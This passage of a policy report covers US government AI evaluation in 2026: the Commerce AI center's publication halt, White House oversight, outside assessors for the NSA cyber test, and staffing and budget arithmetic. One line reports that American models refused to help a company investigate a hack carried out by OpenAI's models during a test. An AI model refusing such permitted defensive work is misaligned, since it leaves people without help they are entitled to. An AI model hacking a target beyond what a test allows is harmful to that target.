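In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats asked for such rules, including a way for companies to present evidence and appeal. They warned that customers who fear losing access to American models may switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though this reflects what investors expected and does not show that customers switched. A stronger example was a company that OpenAI's models had hacked during a test. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the hack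 because American models refused to help.

### The halt in publication

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released the two models, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the Commerce AI center to stop publishing its evaluations. The pause was to last while the government implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. The center could continue testing and sharing results inside the government.

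The halt was partial. The center published reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and it still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate uplift. The center published results on American models in 2024, but new ones have been missing.

The reports on Chinese models have become narrower too. Earlier ones measured censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyber abilities. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to study how far Chinese models follow Communist Party positions and to publish the results "as appropriate".

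Members of both parties objected. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish as much as possible. Budd's office argued that published tests help other researchers improve their own tests and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese software. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked Lutnick why the center had been blocked from publishing and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

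There are good reasons to keep some results secret. As with nuclear tests, the center could hold back a dangerous result until the developer has fixed the problem, and it could permanently leave out the details of successful attacks.

Staying silent also has drawbacks. Because the center published nothing about Fable 5, the fullest public account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from it. A later Just Security article similarly argues that banning Chinese AI without publishing evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

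### Reporting to the White House

The center's staff have also moved closer to the officials who decide what it can publish. In October Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center with him. A White House official said that three of the center's senior staff were transferred because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

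The Associated Press reported in November that the center's officials now answer informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

In the AP report carried by ABC News, critics said the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Pressure can also affect findings without anyone rewriting a report, since a tester who knows that a bad result will embarrass the president's advisers may choose an easier test or describe a clear danger as a possible one.

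Others think the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable 5 case supports the argument about prominence. The center had tested the model but had only a marginal role in the decision, and Transformer points out that nobody in government or the companies is legally required to listen to it. Testers who work closely with decision-makers can at least correct a mistaken claim before it becomes policy.

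Britain's experience suggests that an institute can have access to senior officials and still have its findings made public. The chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI, and the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that the institute found. The reports list none from the American center.

The main problem with the American arrangement is that Cairncross receives the findings and, according to the Journal, also helped stop their publication. Outsiders would have no way to tell if the center's conclusions changed after a White House meeting.

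Simple rules could reduce that danger. Testers could record their conclusions before showing them to any political appointee, and give a copy to congressional committees, with a classified version where necessary. Officials who disagreed would have to say so in a separate document. Another model comes from the intelligence agencies, where a 2004 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to name someone to whom analysts can take complaints about bias or political pressure.

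### Outside assessors for the cyber standard

The NSA's classified test of hacking ability also has a problem with independence. The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it.

The objection is sound even if every director is honest. Suppose the benchmark is good at detecting models that can break into web browsers but poor at detecting those that can attack hospital networks. A model that can attack hospital networks could then score below the threshold, and the people checking the result would be using the same test that missed it. A director could also set the threshold too low and label harmless models.

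The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. Universities or nonprofits run these centers for a government sponsor. The federation suggests four with experience in AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services that federal agencies want to use.

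These centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, though some private evaluators might.

All four depend on the government, though. They work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. An organisation may hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's test is wrong. One of the other three would be a better choice, and it should be able to send its conclusions to Congress as well as to the NSA.

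The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Time may be the harder constraint, because the voluntary framework allows the government only 30 days. If the NSA needs 20 days to test a model and the assessor then needs 15, the work takes 35. They could finish in 20 days by testing at the same time, but the developer would have to trust a second organisation with an unreleased model.

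Existing contracts do not provide spare staff. To assess AI models, the government would have to move experts from other defence work or pay for more of them, and Executive Order 14409 provides no new money.

The benefit also depends on what the assessor examines. If the NSA misses one dangerous model in ten and an assessor with a different test independently misses one in ten, together they will miss only one in a hundred. If the assessor runs the NSA's own benchmark again, it will probably miss the same models and mainly add delay.

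The assessor would have less work if it reviewed the benchmark and threshold before the NSA uses them, and again whenever they change. It could then run its own tests on a sample of models rather than all of them. The sample should include models that scored just below the threshold, because a small error in those cases could determine whether defenders get any warning.

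## The staff, money and facilities the work needs

Outside assessors can check the government's tests, but someone still has to write the tests, run them and explain the results. In late 2026, several of the offices responsible for this work have too few people, no permanent head, or both.

### What a testing unit needs

| What the unit needs | How a shortage shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | Testers use weak prompts and tools, so the model scores below its real ability |
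| Cleared subject experts | Nobody can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon would work |
| Computing power | Testers make fewer attempts with lower token limits, so scores are lower and less certain |
| Secure rooms and networks | Tests leave out every question that is too sensitive for an ordinary computer |
| Test questions kept out of training data | The model may have memorised the answers, so it scores above its real ability |
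| Stable leadership | Staff leave, priorities change and findings reach officials late |
| Power to hire and pay | Jobs stay empty, which makes most of the other shortages worse |

Most of these shortages make a model look safer than it is. Weak prompts, fewer attempts and missing classified tests all hide a model's abilities, although leaked questions raise its score. A poorly funded unit is therefore more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. The score alone does not show this, so a good report also includes the testing time, the number of attempts and what the testers had to leave out.

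### The Commerce AI center

Congress gave the Commerce AI center up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year. It also had a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over 2025 and 2026. That gave it about $15 million for 2026, according to the think tank IFP. The 2026 budget year ended in September, so the center may now have only its basic $10 million.

The loan explains why published comparisons with Britain's AI Security Institute differ. ABC News counts $10 million for the center, about one-eighth of the institute's budget. Transformer counts $15 million and says the institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The institute also has more than three times as many staff as the center.

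By IFP's estimates, each person at the center would cost about $454,000, so $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The calculation starts with the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington, which was $195,200 in 2025. Benefits and other costs bring that to about $350,000. IFP then adds 10% for overhead, and another 18% for outside contracts and computing.

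Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But NIST also tasks the center's small staff with evaluating foreign models, helping write standards and representing the United States abroad.

The center had three heads between April and July 2026. The administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's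 first term.

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was to serve only until the Commerce Department chose a permanent successor (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*), but he was still doing both jobs in November. Other staff have left too, and the White House plans to take three senior officials.

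Transformer's sources said testing continued despite these changes. An acting head can keep tests running but is in a weak position to negotiate with companies or to tell recruits what the job will be in a year.

The center may get more money. The administration asked Congress to give it $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the center needs. IFP estimates that doing all the center's work properly would cost $84 million. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

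The House bill on the center would authorise $20 million, less than the administration requested, because a House rule limits how much such bills can authorise. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, included $100 million. If either bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

NIST could also raise the center's funding by itself. It has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories' core work, and IFP says roughly 70% of that is flexible. Moving about 1.5% of the account to the center would raise its funding from $10 million to $27 million. That would leave less money for NIST's other work, which now includes testing DNA screening software.

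### The Energy Department

The Energy Department has many more scientists and computers than the Commerce Department's AI center, but it is hard to tell how many of them are devoted to assessing the dangers of AI.

Much of the Energy Department's new AI money is for using the technology. Through the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the department is combining its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. In December 2025, it announced more than $320 million in early investments. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that AI agents are already in use across the national laboratories and that the department is building a broader network of them.

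The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, updated May 2026) describes how staff test whether AI models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats or with cyberattacks on the power grid. Staff also assess models' scientific abilities and build facilities where developers can safely try out new AI tools. The page gives no budget for this work.

Spending on using AI is easy to confuse with spending on assessing its risks. A chemist who uses a model to design a better battery and a physicist who checks whether the same model reveals weapons secrets may share a computer, and a budget could label both jobs "AI". If the department cut the physicist's job and hired two more chemists, its AI spending would rise while it learned less about the risks. A separate budget line for risk assessment would show such a change and cost almost nothing.

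The department probably has enough computing power for testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that a secure cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. El Capitan, NNSA's supercomputer at Livermore, has more than 44,000 comparable processors, so even a 512-chip cluster would be about 1% of its size.

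However, evaluators may not be able to use El Capitan when they need it, because it is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. They would need a guaranteed share of its time, and engineers might have to adapt a company's model to run on it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that shortages of classified computing have delayed or killed government AI projects.

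### Homeland Security

In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed closing the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and dividing its work among other parts of Homeland Security. Other offices can take over radiation detectors fairly easily, but it is harder to keep together the few people who understand both AI and these weapons, and who wrote the department's 2024 report on the subject.

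Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office at the time, argues in *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, October 2026) that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. A former head of the office can be expected to defend it, but staffing at CISA, the department's cyber agency, supports her argument.

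CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by mid-2026, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon places technical experts in government, so it has a stake in the shortage. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA.

The administration has defended the cuts by saying they return CISA to its core mission. That argument is less convincing for AI security, because Trump added it to the agency's work in June through Executive Order 14409.

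The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects that the order does not explain how CISA or the NSA will find the staff and money for this. The center says the NSA has mostly avoided steep cuts but lost senior leaders in a political purge in 2025. The National Cyber Director's office, which coordinates much of the work, has only a few dozen staff, and Horizon reports that some of the office's AI specialists have left.

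### A sample budget

Suppose a unit has to evaluate 30 new models a year. It tests each one for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Each of the four tests takes 400 hours of expert time, and the unit has 30 days to finish.

The yearly workload is 30 × 4 × 400 = 48,000 hours. After holidays, training and meetings, a full-time employee might have 1,500 hours a year for testing, so the unit needs 48,000 ÷ 1,500 = 32 testers.

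A unit with 32 testers is enough only if the models arrive evenly through the year. Testing one model takes 1,600 hours, and each tester has about 123 hours in 30 days, so each model occupies 13 testers for the whole period. The unit can finish only two models in that time. If releases came at random, four or more would arrive in about a quarter of all 30-day periods, and handling four takes 52 testers. In quieter periods, the 52 would have time to write new tests.

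With one support employee for every eight testers, a ratio within IFP's range, the unit has 59 people. At $454,000 each, they cost about $27 million a year. The administration requested about the same amount for the Commerce AI center, but the center also works on standards and international policy, which this unit does not. A budget of $10 million would pay for about 20 testers and two support staff, enough to evaluate one model at a time.

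The next table starts from the 52 testers and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Easier case | Testers needed | Harder case | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per test | 100 | 13 | 1,600 | 208 |
| Models arriving together | 3 | 39 | 6 | 78 |
| Kinds of risk | 3 | 39 | 6 | 78 |
| Deadline | 60 days | At least 32 | 15 days | 104 |

The number of hours per test matters most because it could plausibly vary far more than the other numbers. A hundred hours might be enough to run a ready-made set of questions and check the answers. Serious red-teaming of a single risk could take 1,600 hours, or a month's work for 13 people. IFP notes that testers may need to try many set-ups to bring out a model's full ability. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of output to see whether the model failed because a question was faulty. AI tools can do some of this reading, but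 someone has to check the tools.

A longer deadline lets the unit spread out the busy periods, but the yearly workload still takes 32 people. Some tests take more than 30 days however many staff the unit has. The large laboratory trial with beginners, for example, took about eight weeks.

The calculation also assumes that any tester can do any test. If each model's nuclear test takes 50 hours of work by a weapons physicist with the right clearance, four models arriving together need 200 hours, or two such physicists. A unit with only one would not finish the nuclear tests on time, even if it hired 20 more programmers.

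### Better pay and faster hiring

AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times the top of the normal federal pay scale. NIST can exceed that scale for some senior scientists, and agencies can hire certain experts outside the usual competitive process. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use these powers for AI experts but gave them no new ones. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to create a new power to hire "Highly Qualified AI Experts". It also criticizes slow hiring and rules that make new employees sell investments.

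Higher pay is probably worth the cost. Paying 20 senior testers an extra $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, about a ninth of the sample budget, and skilled testers may need fewer hours to find the same danger. The investment rules are harder to relax. Many AI researchers own shares in the companies they have worked for, but a tester with a large stake in one developer should not judge its models or its rivals'.

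The most visible hiring effort is the Tech Force, a two-year programme run by the government's personnel office. It had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). They work across many agencies, so probably only a few test AI models. Two years is also short for classified work. If a clearance takes six months, an engineer spends a quarter of the appointment waiting for it.

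### Borrowing experts

In NSPM-11, Trump also ordered an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts whom agencies can call on. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats this as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently hire all the AI talent it would need in a crisis.

The personnel office had until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts" to set up the reserve, so it could have met the deadline without enrolling anyone. It is unclear how far the work has got. In 2021 a national commission on AI proposed a similar part-time civilian reserve of technologists, but Congress never created it. In *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) questions whether the new reserve can succeed where an earlier one stalled.

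A reserve would be most useful in busy periods. A unit with 39 permanent testers could evaluate three models at once and call up 13 reservists when a fourth arrived. But many people with the right skills work for AI developers, which are likely to be busiest at the same time. These reservists also could not test their employer's model, and rival developers might not want to give them access to theirs.

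Agencies can already use secondments to borrow staff from each other and, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from universities and nonprofits. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and nonprofit partnerships, as well as ordinary jobs, as ways to work with the Commerce AI center. IFP calls secondments a piecemeal solution that could not staff even a minimal center. Loans between agencies also don't increase the government's total number of experts, so if NNSA lends out a physicist, its own tests may take longer.

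The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* concludes that the existing routes would be too slow and too small in a crisis. It recommends that agencies find out which experts they already have, and that they arrange contracts and reservists' security clearances in advance. These steps make sense whatever happens to the reserve, because a 30-day test leaves no time for a background check.

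### Laboratory contracts and the AI test range

Contracts with the Energy Department's laboratories would solve several problems. Outside organisations run most of the laboratories, so the scientists there are not on the federal pay scale. The nuclear weapons laboratories also have cleared experts and secure buildings, and they already work for other agencies. If the Commerce AI center paid them for a fixed number of expert hours each month, it could plan its work to meet a 30-day deadline. The contract would have to guarantee those hours, because the laboratories would otherwise put a problem with a warhead first.

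NSPM-11 also provides for an AI test range. Officials had until 3 September to produce a wider plan for secure computing that includes the range, but the memorandum sets no opening date, and building it depends on money from Congress. The range is mainly for testing systems the security agencies want to use. It could also host tests of how a model might help a terrorist, but the agencies' own projects would probably fill the schedule unless someone reserved time for these tests.

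### A larger national center

The Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 proposal would turn the Commerce Department's AI center into a much larger "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Its director could warn the president directly about urgent AI threats.

The center would run its most sensitive tests on its own computers, cut off from the internet and secure enough to resist foreign intelligence services. Less sensitive work would run on the Energy Department's machines. Congress would authorise the center for five years, and GAO would review it after three.

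The strongest reason to start soon is that secure facilities take a long time to build. The federation expected the center to need at least 18 months to reach full capacity, so if work began in January 2027, the center would not reach it before mid-2028. The federation warned that without a secure facility, hosting model weights at the center would carry an unacceptable risk of theft.

But setting up a separate facility would alone cost as much as funding the 59-person unit in the sample budget for about six to ten years. Hiring testers first and running the classified tests at the weapons laboratories makes more sense. Planning for the facility could start now at little cost, and Congress could pay for the building if the laboratories cannot provide enough time or security.

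### Relying on private evaluators

Private evaluators could do much of the testing for less public money. They can hire quickly and pay market salaries, and they are not bound by the federal rules on investments. Some already work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commerce AI center has relied on the company Scale AI to build a chemistry test, FedScoop reported. According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would have the center license private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

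These evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for income, and they usually lack classified knowledge. The government would also need its own experts to judge their work. If one evaluator concluded that a model gives dangerous help with a virus and another disagreed, officials without their own testers would have no good way to decide which was right.

Checking private work would take fewer people than doing all the tests. If checking took 100 hours for each kind of risk instead of 400, the unit in the sample budget would still need 13 testers for its busy periods, more than half of the 22 people the Commerce AI center's $10 million would pay for.
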